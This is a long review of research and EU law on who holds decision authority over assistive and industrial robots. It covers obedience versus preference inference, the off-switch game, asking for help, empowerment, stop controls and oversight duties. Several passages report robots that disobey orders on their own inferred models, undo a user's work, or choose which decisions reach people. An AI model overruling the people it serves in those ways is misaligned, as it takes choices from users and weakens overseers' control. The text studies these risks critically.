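*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to estimate what the person prefers, then takes the action that scores best on that estimate. Because people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, the second robot does better on average than the obedient one if its model of the person is correct, and it can do so only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it ends up following an order only when it would have chosen that action anyway. It has the most to gain when people make many mistakes, although it also learns more slowly from them.

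This result depends on the robot having the right model of what matters to the person. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out some of the features that mattered disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. For example, a robot arm that scores drinks by temperature and distance, but has no feature for pain relief, would treat a request for painkillers as a mistake. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

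They also propose a way to check the robot's model. For the first ten orders, say, the robot does what the person tells it to, even if its model rates another action higher. For each order, it also works out whether it would have obeyed if it had acted on a model that had learned from that order alone. With a sound model of the type they recommend, the answer should nearly always be yes. If it is often no, the model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. In simulation, this removed much of the harm from missing features. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should "err on the side of obedience" in the meantime.

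A designer could easily build a model that leaves out the person's interest in making the choice themselves. Someone may prefer a slightly worse cup of tea that they chose to a better one that the robot arm chose for them. A robot using such a model will overrule people more often than its own standard justifies.

These problems favour a fixed right of veto, meaning that the robot stops when the person says so, whatever its software has inferred. In the milk example, the software estimates a 0.7 chance that the person wants milk and, because their hand shakes, a 0.5 chance that they answer wrongly. If those estimates are right, the robot should pour without asking, and insisting on an answer would lower the average payoff by 0.25. But if the person actually wants milk only three times in ten and answers wrongly only one time in ten, pouring averages −1.5, while leaving the choice to them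 averages 0.33. The veto's benefit when the software is wrong is therefore much larger than the loss it causes when the software is right.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach, giving the robot a few additional objectives, including one about whether the off switch still works. In a one-step version of Garber and colleagues' game, these objectives guarantee that the robot accepts correction.

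Letting a person veto a robot's action is a weaker requirement than making the robot ask first. The off-switch game treats the two as the same, because the robot can only let the person intervene by proposing an action and waiting. A real robot arm can start moving slowly towards the milk and stop if the person objects, which avoids a question whenever its guess is right. This works for reaching but not for pouring, because pouring can't be undone. A sensible rule would let the person veto at any time and have the robot ask only before steps that are hard to undo.

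### How a robot decides that it needs to ask

To ask only when necessary, a robot needs a measure of its own doubt, and a language model's stated confidence is a poor one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, addressed this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers containing the right one at a chosen rate. Their system, KnowNo, became the starting point for much later work. It uses a large language model to plan, and it works like this:

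1. The language model receives a description of the scene and the person's instruction, and proposes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.
2. Before the robot goes into use, people mark the correct option in 400 example scenarios. For each example, the software records 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
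3. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, such as 15%. The software sorts the 400 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 341st, which is 85% of 401, rounded up. If that score is 0.8, the model gave the correct option a probability of at least 0.2 in 341 of the examples.
4. In a new scene, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

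(In practice, the researchers make the cut-off slightly stricter, to allow for an unlucky sample of examples.)

Suppose someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the model scores the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both pass the cut-off and the robot asks which one. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the metal bowl's score might have dropped to 0.05, below the cut-off, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

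The method works even with a badly calibrated model, but it asks more questions. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the original model needed help in 67% of cases. An older model, GPT-3.5, favoured some answer letters over others regardless of what they stood for. It still met the target in a test of planning alone, but needed help in 86% of cases.

The guarantee is narrower than it sounds, for several reasons:

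- It covers the plan and not the movement. The kitchen robot settled on a correct plan in 87% of cases, compared with 62% when it never asked, but it completed the task in only 76%.
- It holds on average, across situations like those in the examples. If one request in twenty concerns medicine, a robot could get every one of those wrong and still be right 85% of the time. In a home unlike the examples, the guarantee may not hold at all.
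- It assumes that the description of the scene includes the relevant objects, and that people answer correctly. Someone who says yes just to end the conversation breaks the second assumption.

The fifth option lets KnowNo ask about something that isn't on its list, which many systems that infer goals can't do. Choosing the error rate also gives the user some real authority, because they decide how many mistakes to accept in return for fewer questions. A household could reasonably want a rate of 1% for medicine and 20% for tidying, but each rate would need its own set of examples.

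Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) dealt with the first gap in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their software generates several possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. A model that handles both images and text then picks the descriptions that match the instruction, or "none of the above". If it picks several, the robot asks what the person meant. If it picks only "none of the above", the robot asks for help with the movement itself and learns from the correction. A person can clarify an instruction in a second by saying "the left one", but showing a robot how to grip a jug takes effort, and someone with limited arm movement may be unable to do it.

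Flagging uncertainty doesn't catch every error. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) tested a surgical robot's software on 60 ambiguous requests. The software correctly filled in the missing information in 35 and marked 16 as uncertain. In the other nine, a large number for an operating theatre, it neither resolved the ambiguity nor marked the request as uncertain.

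### The burden of too many questions

A robot that asks well can still ask too often. When KnowNo sorted toy food on a table, it asked for help in 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. That rate may be acceptable in a laboratory, but it would be tiring at every meal, particularly for someone who speaks slowly or answers with a switch. Wrong guesses interrupt people too. Participants in the study by Fu and colleagues complained that a rival assistance method "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

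One remedy is to shrink the set of plausible options. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model with conformal prediction in mind, so that fewer options pass the cut-off and the robot needs help less often. Another is to ask better questions. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) presents a method for choosing questions that rule out many possibilities and are easy to answer. If there are eight cups in a cupboard, asking what colour the cup is might identify the right one immediately, whereas listing all eight would be tedious.

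Asking at the right moment also helps. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used 134 simulated missions to train a robot's software to estimate how much progress the robot would make by itself and how much it would make after a person stepped in. The robot tended to ask for help when the estimate was low without help and high with it.

Twenty people then supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. They could place waypoints to guide it when it got stuck, and meanwhile had to check the objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with the learned alerts, and one with alerts triggered by fixed rules, such as when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds.

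| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned alerts led to more exploration with fewer interruptions and less work. Trust did not differ significantly between the three conditions, and people rated the two kinds of alert about equally useful. Workload was highest without alerts because participants had to keep checking on the robot themselves, which suggests that a few well-timed questions can reduce the effort of supervising a robot.

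Jiang and colleagues tested only one task, and most participants were novices. The alerts also asked people for help in getting somewhere, not about their preferences, which matters if a designer uses the method in a kitchen. When the aim is to map a tunnel, it is reasonable to send fewer alerts if an operator's help is unlikely to be useful. But a person choosing their own lunch is the authority on what they want, however slowly they answer, and a robot arm that learned to stop asking slow people would take that decision from them.

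### Helping without guessing the goal

A robot can sometimes avoid both guessing and asking by making it easier for people to do things themselves. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the example of someone whose way down a hallway is blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the other end, or move the objects so the person can walk wherever they like.

They measure this kind of help by empowerment, which is how much a person's actions can affect what happens next:

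empowerment = max [H(outcome) − H(outcome | actions)]

H is entropy, the same measure of spread that some systems use to set the robot's share of control. The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the outcome before they know the person's action, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once they know it. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. Someone who can reach only the cup and the bottle has log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the arm also slides the medicine box and a jug within their reach, they have log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

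The arm does this without estimating which of the four objects the person wants, so the medicine doesn't need to be on a list of likely goals. But the software must still register the box as an object, or bringing it closer won't raise the score.

Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference on a grid where a simulated person was hemmed in by blocks that only the assistant could move. When the person started in the centre and the assistant considered two goals, including the right one, goal inference succeeded every time, in 2.6 steps on average. When the right goal was missing, it succeeded in 55% of trials. Empowerment always succeeded but took 4.8 steps. Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the person's real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither of them moved again.

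The researchers also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a software copilot. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the copilot used a rough substitute based on how widely the craft's final positions varied over ten random continuations. Adding this measure to the copilot's objective raised successful landings from 17% to 33%. The modified copilot steadied the craft so that people could steer it, although some noticed that they had less control over the side thrusters. Participants rated their control higher with this copilot, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

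The rough substitute did not scale well to harder problems. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) presents a version that a robot can learn from experience. This version measures the influence a person has when they behave as they usually do, rather than the largest influence they could have, so an option they would never use counts for little.

In the cooking game Overcooked, Myers and colleagues' assistant scored 91 in a cramped kitchen, compared with 39 for an assistant that inferred the person's goals and 5 for the earlier empowerment method. An assistant that moved at random scored 69, so the other two assistants were getting in the way. All the people in these tests were simulated. Myers and colleagues also prove that high empowerment guarantees a certain level of average success, but the proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over everything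 that could happen, which is not true at breakfast, for example.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) later tested the idea with real users of a programming assistant. They trained the assistant to write only the predictable part of the next passage of code and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. They wanted to avoid clarifying questions, which can break a programmer's concentration. Of 18 participants, 78% preferred the assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions than the alternative, and people accepted a larger share of them. A robot arm could similarly pick up the jug, carry it to the glasses and wait until the person steers towards one of them.

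A robot that empowers one person can leave another with less influence. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to grid worlds like those of Du and colleagues and trained the assistant to empower only its user. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less influence than with a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated layouts, although nobody had programmed the assistant to obstruct the bystander. In a shared kitchen, an arm that kept everything within reach of a wheelchair user might block the cupboard for everyone else. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that combines the long-term power of everyone affected and penalizes unequal distributions. Someone must still decide how much inequality is too much, and in a home that decision belongs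 to the people who live there.

People also don't always want more options, and nearly every decision they carry out closes some off. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot kept the spacecraft hovering instead of letting it land, because a landed craft can no longer go anywhere else. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child will have fewer choices of holiday, but that nobody wants an assistant to stop them from having the child.

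Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference, which was faster when the list of goals was short and correct. At the kitchen table, the arm could bring things within reach while its estimate of the person's choice is uncertain, then help with one of them once the choice is clear. It would also need to accept instructions that deliberately reduce the person's options. If someone trying to eat fewer biscuits asks the arm to put them on the top shelf, an arm that maximised the person's options would leave the packet on the table.

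## Stopping and overriding the robot, and what the law demands

A person's right to veto a robot's action depends on a physical device, such as a button, a switch or a handle, that works before any harm happens. European law regulates these devices in detail, but mainly to prevent injuries.

### Ways to intervene

People can interrupt a robot or take it over in several ways:

- **Emergency stop.** Anyone nearby can press a button to avert danger. The button stays engaged until someone releases it, and releasing it permits a restart but does not cause one.
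- **Protective stop.** A safety device stops the robot automatically. ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a manual for an ABB robot controller, gives the example of sensors that detect a person's presence.
- **Enabling switch.** The robot moves only while the operator holds a switch. Most of these switches have three positions and allow movement only in the middle one, so the robot stops whether a startled operator lets go or squeezes hard.
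- **Hand guidance.** The operator takes hold of the arm, or a handle on it, and moves it directly.
- **Remote takeover.** An operator elsewhere steers the robot over a network, as 1X's employees do when a household robot cannot yet do a chore.

A protective stop keeps people safe but adds little to their authority, because a sensor triggers it whether or not they want the robot to stop. An enabling switch lets the operator stop the robot at any time, but holding it is tiring. Someone with limited arm movement may be unable to reach an emergency button and might need one beside their head or under their chin. Stopping by voice would be easier for some people, but it fails if the software misrecognizes the command.

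When someone takes over a robot remotely, two people could end up steering it at once. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires that using one control position on a machine block the others, except for their stop controls. A person beside a remotely guided robot may therefore be unable to steer it with the joystick, but must still be able to use the stop button.

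### What a stop does to power and motion

The international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* and Universal Robots' *Glossary*, both from a maker of collaborative arms, explain how they work on a robot:

| Category | Power to the motors | Motion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off immediately | Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its planned path |
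| 1 | Stays on until the arm has stopped, then goes off | The arm slows down under control, along its path |
| 2 | Stays on | The arm slows down under control and then holds its position under power |

Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* notes that an arm's joints keep turning by inertia after the power is cut, so the brakes must engage at the same moment as the cut. Universal Robots says its arms use this kind of stop, called category 0, when they exceed a safety limit or detect a fault. The controller itself may have failed in those cases, so it makes sense not to rely on it to slow the arm.

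Someone who has merely changed their mind usually needs a category 2 stop, which halts the arm but leaves the power on. Nothing is wrong with the arm, and they will probably want to use it again within seconds. The Machinery Regulation allows this kind of stop if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state. But the stop relies on working motors and software, so the person also needs a separate emergency stop in case it fails.

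### Whether there is time to intervene

A person can prevent an outcome only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the robot to stop < time until the outcome is irreversible

Suppose an arm is moving towards a bottle at 0.25 metres a second. The person needs 0.7 seconds to notice the mistake, 0.3 seconds to decide and 0.5 seconds to press the button, and in those 1.5 seconds the arm travels 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 metres. If it then brakes evenly over 0.2 seconds, it travels another 0.025 metres, for a total of 0.4 metres. The person can therefore stop the arm before it reaches a bottle 0.5 metres away, but not one 0.3 metres away.

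If a user needed four seconds to respond, the arm would travel a metre before it began to brake. To keep that distance to 0.375 metres, the arm would have to move at about 0.09 metres a second. A safe speed therefore depends on the user as well as the robot, and designers should measure response times when the user is tired.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, the half of the industrial standard that covers the robot itself, includes a method for measuring stopping time and distance, and functions that limit both. The method and functions deal only with the last term on the left of the inequality. The time to notice can be much longer than the other terms, for example when the paths to the right and wrong objects coincide at first, or when automation bias leads the person to assume that the robot is right. A remote operator also sees everything late, and a network delay of half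 a second adds 0.125 metres at the speed in the example.

Designers can also give people more time to override a robot by delaying the irreversible step. If a tidying robot keeps everything it would throw away in a box for a week, an owner who comes home in the evening can still rescue a child's drawing. The same owner might be too late even when standing beside a robot that feeds paper straight into a shredder.

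### When stopping does harm

Stopping a robot partway through an action can be worse than letting it finish. If an arm freezes while pouring tea, the pot stays tilted and the tea keeps flowing. A robot that stops while helping someone out of a chair leaves them half standing, and may drop them if its power goes off. If an arm has trapped a hand against a table, locking the brakes keeps the hand there. ISO's Part 1 therefore also covers moving a robot without drive power.

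The Machinery Regulation addresses some of these dangers. An emergency stop must halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and where necessary it must trigger certain protective movements or allow someone to trigger them. The Regulation does not require an emergency stop where one would not reduce the risk. A machine must also not drop what it is holding when the power or network fails.

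Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that industrial teams approve a set of exit states in advance, so that a robot that loses its authorisation midway ends up in a safe state. Some factories already define these states in their control software, but Gill-Lakhowal advises checking that they cover every case.

For an arm in a kitchen, the right end state depends on what the arm is doing:

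| When the person says stop | What freezing would do | Possible end state |
|---|---|---|
| The hand is empty and touching nothing | Usually no harm | Freeze |
| The arm is carrying hot tea | Leave the cup hanging, perhaps over the person's lap | Put the cup down on the nearest clear surface |
| The arm is pouring | Let the tea keep flowing | Turn the pot upright, then hold it still |
| The robot is helping someone stand | Leave them half standing | Keep supporting them and lower them slowly, unless they choose to stand |

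An agreed end state must specify where the robot and anything it holds will finish, whether the gripper stays closed, how long the final movement is allowed to take, and who can restart the robot. It also needs a fallback in case the nearest surface is full, and the robot must keep enough power to complete the movement. The person who uses the arm should help choose the end states because they know, for example, whether they can safely sit back down.

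A badly chosen end state can make the veto useless. If the approved way for a robot carrying tea to respond to "stop" is to finish the delivery, the button does not change the outcome. After a stop command, the robot should make only the movements that safety requires, and these should not bring it closer to the goal the person has just rejected.

Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing a system by withdrawing its authorisation at random moments and comparing its behaviour with the approved plan. Engineers should also document how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors. In a household version, someone could press stop at different points while the robot pours cold water.

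### Stopping a robot and redirecting it

A person who can only stop a robot can choose only between the robot's plan and no action. This is enough if they want the arm to leave their tea alone, but not if they want their medicine. Switching the robot off has a value of zero in the off-switch game, but for someone who wants their medicine it could mean a missed dose.

The robot may repeat its mistake after a stop. An arm in a category 2 stop can keep its planned path, so pressing "resume" may send it back to the cup. The designer could program the software to rule out the goal the arm was moving towards when the person stopped it. But if the goal set contains only the cup and the bottle, ruling out the cup raises the probability of the bottle to 100%, and the arm moves towards the bottle instead.

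A better default would be to restart with the blending weight at zero, so that the arm follows only the person's commands until they ask for help again. They could then steer to the medicine box even though it is not one of the software's goals. This takes more effort than assisted steering, and some people will need another way to indicate an object, such as speech or pointing at a camera image.

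Hand guidance also lets people redirect an arm if they are strong enough and within reach. With remote takeover, the person at the table has to tell the operator what they want, and the operator has to agree to do it. This can help when the software can't handle a situation, but the person then depends on a stranger instead of the robot.

### Rules for industrial robots and other machines

Part 1 of ISO 10218:2025, the industrial standard, treats the robot as an incomplete machine. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished application, including which machines each emergency stop controls and how local and remote controls work together.

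The 2025 edition is much more detailed than the one it replaced. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that it requires more than 20 safety functions, whereas the 2011 edition required only a few. It also incorporates an earlier specification for collaborative robots, whose methods the consultancy IBF Solutions lists:

- hand-guided control
- speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows down or stops as people approach
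- power and force limiting, which keeps any contact below harmful levels

Only an application can count as collaborative, so a factory cannot meet the standard just by buying a suitable arm. None of the three methods checks whether the arm is doing what the worker wants. Hand-guided control comes closest, because the worker moves the arm. The other two protect people equally well whether the arm fetches the right part or the wrong one.

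The standard is voluntary. The European edition of Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), describes itself as one way to meet the Machinery Directive of 2006. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard under that directive, a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to meet the directive's requirements, but only those the standard covers. The new Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

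The Machinery Regulation adds requirements for machines that change their own behaviour, for example by learning, and work with varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space. Where relevant, it must tell operators in an understandable way what it will do and why. People must also be able to correct it at all times "in order to maintain its inherent safety".

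Other requirements for machinery in general would also help people keep control. Designers must allow for differences in operators' strength and stamina, and avoid monitoring tasks that demand long concentration. The Uber safety driver's whole job was monitoring of this kind. The movement of a control must also be consistent with its effect. That rule seems hard to reconcile with a joystick that can turn an arm by at most 14.5 degrees because the robot supplies most of the command.

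However, the Regulation permits a machine in automatic mode to start without human intervention if this creates no hazard. A robot that starts helping because it has inferred a goal can therefore comply with the Regulation even if no one told it to start.

The Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. This exclusion probably covers many cleaning robots, but it is less clear whether a humanoid that does chores counts as a household appliance.

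### Which robots the AI Act covers, and from when

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems. Article 13 requires providers to design these systems so that deployers, the organisations or professionals who use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that explain the system's capabilities, limitations, known risks and oversight measures. The provider of a high-risk assistive arm should state in the instructions that the arm cannot help with objects missing from its goal set.

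The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the current duty of human oversight. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system in a safe state. The AI Act therefore distinguishes between stopping a system and overriding its output, and requires that people can do both.

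A robot's AI can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes emotion recognition and some ways of allocating work or monitoring workers. The second is if the AI is a product covered by the product safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. The definition now excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience or automation, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. Software that suggests which cup to fetch would probably fall outside the definition if it only displayed its suggestion. But if its output moves a cup of hot tea towards someone's face, a failure could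 injure them.

Even then, the high-risk category applies only if the machine also needs outside assessment. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of machinery that do, including machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning. A learned vision system that stops an arm when it detects a hand could qualify, while software that only infers the worker's goal probably would not, even if it greatly influences what the robot does.

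The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, with different dates for different robots:

| Robot | How the oversight and information duties apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk because of a use listed in Annex III | Directly, through Articles 13 and 14 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk assistive arm sold as a medical device | Directly, through Articles 13 and 14 | 2 August 2028 |
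| High-risk industrial robot covered by the Machinery Regulation | Through new requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

For most high-risk robots, the relevant date is 2 August 2028. Industrial robots are different because the Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The law firm Freshfields notes that medical devices stay fully within the AI Act, but an assistive arm sold as a medical device is high-risk only if the medical device rules require outside assessment.

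The new duties will also reach existing products slowly. A company that lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, unless the design changes significantly. Someone who buys an assistive arm in 2030 could still receive a design that never had to comply with Article 14.

### What compliance proves

Compliance is good evidence that a manufacturer has assessed the risk of injury and fitted suitable safeguards. These safeguards matter for decision authority too, because a person whose stop button doesn't work has little power over the robot. But compliance does not show that the robot pursues the goal the person chose.

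Gill-Lakhowal notes that an industrial robot's action can be safe but still unauthorised. Similarly, the arm at the kitchen table could meet every safety requirement described above and hurt nobody, but leave the person without medicine because it fetched the cup instead. It could move slowly, stay within its permitted space, announce that it is fetching the cup because the person pushed left, and stop safely when they press the button.

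The records required by law may not help a user find out why the medicine box is missing. The Machinery Regulation requires certain machines to keep data on safety-related decisions for one year and a log of interventions and safety software versions for five, but only so that national authorities can check conformity. To trace the missing box to whoever wrote the goal set, the user would need a different log and a right to see it.

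Article 14 of the AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and it permits overriding a system's output even when there is no danger. A disabled person could reasonably argue that a robot arm that keeps them from their chosen medicine threatens their independence, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises. But the article gives the override to the people assigned to oversee the system. The Act does not treat someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer, so in a care home the overseer might be a member of staff rather than the resident using the joystick.

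Industrial workers may get less from the new machinery rules than Article 14 would have given them. The Omnibus directs the Commission to reflect the AI Act's relevant requirements by adding "health and safety requirements" to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission could preserve workers' power to override a robot's output for any reason, or limit that power to preventing injury. Under the narrower rule, a worker could stop an arm that was about to hit them, but would have no legal right to redirect one that was assembling the wrong part without endangering anyone.

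## Dividing decisions between people and robots, and measuring who is in control

A stop button lets a person intervene once a robot is moving. Before then, someone or something has to decide who does each job and which choices the person will be asked to make. If the robot decides this, the person can keep the right to overrule it and still never hear about decisions they would have wanted to make.

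### Who assigns the work

*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) tested how much of the task assignment people want to do themselves. Twenty-four participants each led a small team that assembled a Lego model from eight kits of parts. The team had to fetch and inspect each kit before building it. The participant and a human assistant could fetch or build, while the robot, a wheeled PR2, could only fetch.

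Each participant tried three arrangements: assigning every job themselves, picking only their own jobs and leaving the rest to the robot, and letting the robot assign everything. In all three, the robot's software put the jobs in order and told everyone when to start.

| | Participant assigns all jobs | Participant picks own jobs | Robot assigns all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning time | 315 s | 108 s | 30 s |
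| Assembly time | 582 s | 564 s | 520 s |
| Total | 897 s | 672 s | 550 s |

Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the jobs, and least willing when they had to do it themselves. The researchers had expected people to like the middle arrangement best. One participant said that planning for three workers was "a headache". Another disagreed strongly: "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." A few suggested that the robot should assign the jobs but let people override it when they felt bored or overwhelmed, which none of the three arrangements allowed.

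Gombolay and colleagues recommend giving robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team, but their result is narrower. Participants gave up authority over a schedule when everyone already agreed on what to build and the possible schedules differed mainly in speed. To keep that authority, they had to allocate 16 subtasks with pen and paper, which an algorithm could do in seconds. People may gladly let a robot assign tasks and still want to decide what the team makes.

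The participants were also students and young professionals whose jobs were not at stake, and each spent about 90 minutes on the experiment. A factory worker who gets the same dull job from the robot every day for a year might come to value the choice more. Gombolay and colleagues call for longer studies with manufacturing workers for this reason.

In a second experiment, a person replaced the robot as co-leader and pretended to write the schedules, which came from the same algorithm. Participants trusted the human co-leader more than the robot. They thought more highly of the robot when it took over the scheduling, but their opinion of the human depended much less on how much of the scheduling that person did.

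The co-leader also affected how much work people gave themselves. With a robot partner, participants who picked their own jobs took on about 12% more work than the algorithm would have given them; with a human partner, they took on about 11% less. The researchers suggest that people underestimate how long their own work will take and overestimate how long others will need, perhaps especially for robots.

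### Steering the division by voice

In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026) let people divide the work with a robot during the task instead of in advance. Fourteen participants each worked with a robot arm to assemble two flat figures from 14 coloured pieces. In one condition, a screen showed which pieces were assigned to the person and which to the robot. In the other, the person took any piece they liked and used ordinary speech to tell the robot what to do, such as "Finish the left figure, I'll do the right one".

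The software gives every piece a cost, and the robot places the piece with the lowest cost above zero. The cost is the product of several numbers:

- **Availability** is 0 if the piece is already in place, if another piece has to go first, or if taking it could get in the way of what the person is doing. Otherwise it is 1.
- **Preference** is 0.01 if the person has asked the robot to place the piece, 100 if the person wants to place it, and 1 if they have said nothing about it.
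- **Distance** is a number up to 1 that is higher for pieces near the person's hand, so the robot tends to leave those to the person.

Suppose an available piece close to the person has a distance cost of 0.9, and one further away has a cost of 0.3. Without instructions, the robot takes the further piece. If the person asks it to place the closer piece, that piece's cost falls to 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the robot takes it instead.

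The way the software corrects mistakes can also work against the person. If it judges that they have put a piece in the wrong place, it multiplies the cost of that piece by 0.001, and the robot soon moves it. Even a piece that the person had claimed for themselves would then cost at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, less than most pieces nobody had mentioned. The correction helps when the figure's design is fixed, as it was in the researchers' demonstration with one expert user. But the software treats any difference from the stored design as a mistake, so if someone decided to give the figure a different foot, the robot could undo their work.

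In the main study, 12 of the 14 participants preferred the voice condition. They felt less forced into particular actions and less frustrated, and found the robot easier to predict. All of them recognised that their voice commands had influenced its choices. In the other condition, only 31% correctly identified distance and the rules about which piece goes first as the basis for the assignments, while 38% could not understand the assignments and 30% had not paid attention. (These percentages do not match whole numbers out of 14, so an answer may be missing.)

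The gap between 100% and 31% exaggerates the difference in understanding, because remembering an instruction you have just given is easier than working out two hidden rules. Distance and the order of the pieces also influenced the robot in the voice condition, but Merlo and colleagues do not report how many people in that condition noticed them.

In both studies, people preferred the arrangement that finished sooner, although the studies seem to disagree about whether people want to divide the work. The robot's schedule was faster for the Lego model, and free choice was faster for the coloured figures, partly because participants placed an average of 8.7 pieces instead of the seven the screen would have assigned them. Exercising authority also took much less effort in the second study, where a person could do it by reaching for a piece or saying a sentence.

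But speed doesn't fully explain the preference. Of the 12 people who preferred the voice condition, three mentioned speed as a reason, while five said that they liked being in charge, directing the robot or deciding for themselves. An experiment could separate the two motives by making the arrangement that gives people more choice the slower one and counting how many still prefer it.

The robot takes account of a new voice command only when it chooses its next piece. This matters outside the laboratory because someone who says "leave that one" while the arm is already reaching will have to wait or use a separate stop control.

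### When the robot decides which decisions reach the person

The Rotterdam fire service sends robots into buildings that are too dangerous for firefighters. Operators steer most firefighting robots remotely at present, which is hard work. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, propose giving them variable autonomy, a design in which the person, the robot or both can raise or lower the robot's independence during operation. The version they describe divides decisions according to how morally sensitive they are:

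1. Before the robot goes into use, researchers ask people how sensitive various situations are, and use the answers to build a formula.
2. During a fire, the robot applies the formula to each decision, such as whether to send a firefighter in to rescue someone.
3. If the situation is not sensitive enough, the robot decides. Otherwise it passes the decision to the operator and explains the situation.
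4. The operator can take back any decision the robot has kept.

The operator no longer has to approve every turn in a corridor, but still decides whether to risk a firefighter's life. They make the decisions that the robot refers to them (human in the loop) and supervise those it makes itself (human on the loop).

This approach is weak because the robot decides which decisions to leave to people. It can get this wrong even when everyone agrees about right and wrong, because a formula covers only the features somebody put into it. For example, a tidying robot whose formula left out who made a drawing could throw it away without asking the owner.

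Verhagen and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They require the robot to identify sensitive situations well enough and give explanations that make the operator aware of the moral issues without biasing the decision. They also warn that an operator with too much or too little to do may miss moral decisions that the robot makes by mistake.

### Counting the decisions people take back

To measure how well an operator supervises such a robot, Verhagen and colleagues borrow four terms from signal detection theory, which studies how people pick out a signal from noise. The terms apply to the decisions that the robot keeps for itself:

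| | Operator takes the decision back | Operator leaves it with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The decision was morally sensitive | Hit | Miss |
| The decision was not morally sensitive | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Two rates follow from these counts:

hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

true discovery rate = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

Suppose a robot keeps 50 decisions, of which ten are sensitive. The operator takes back six of those ten and nine of the other 40. The hit rate is 6/10, or 60%, and the true discovery rate is 6/15, or 40%.

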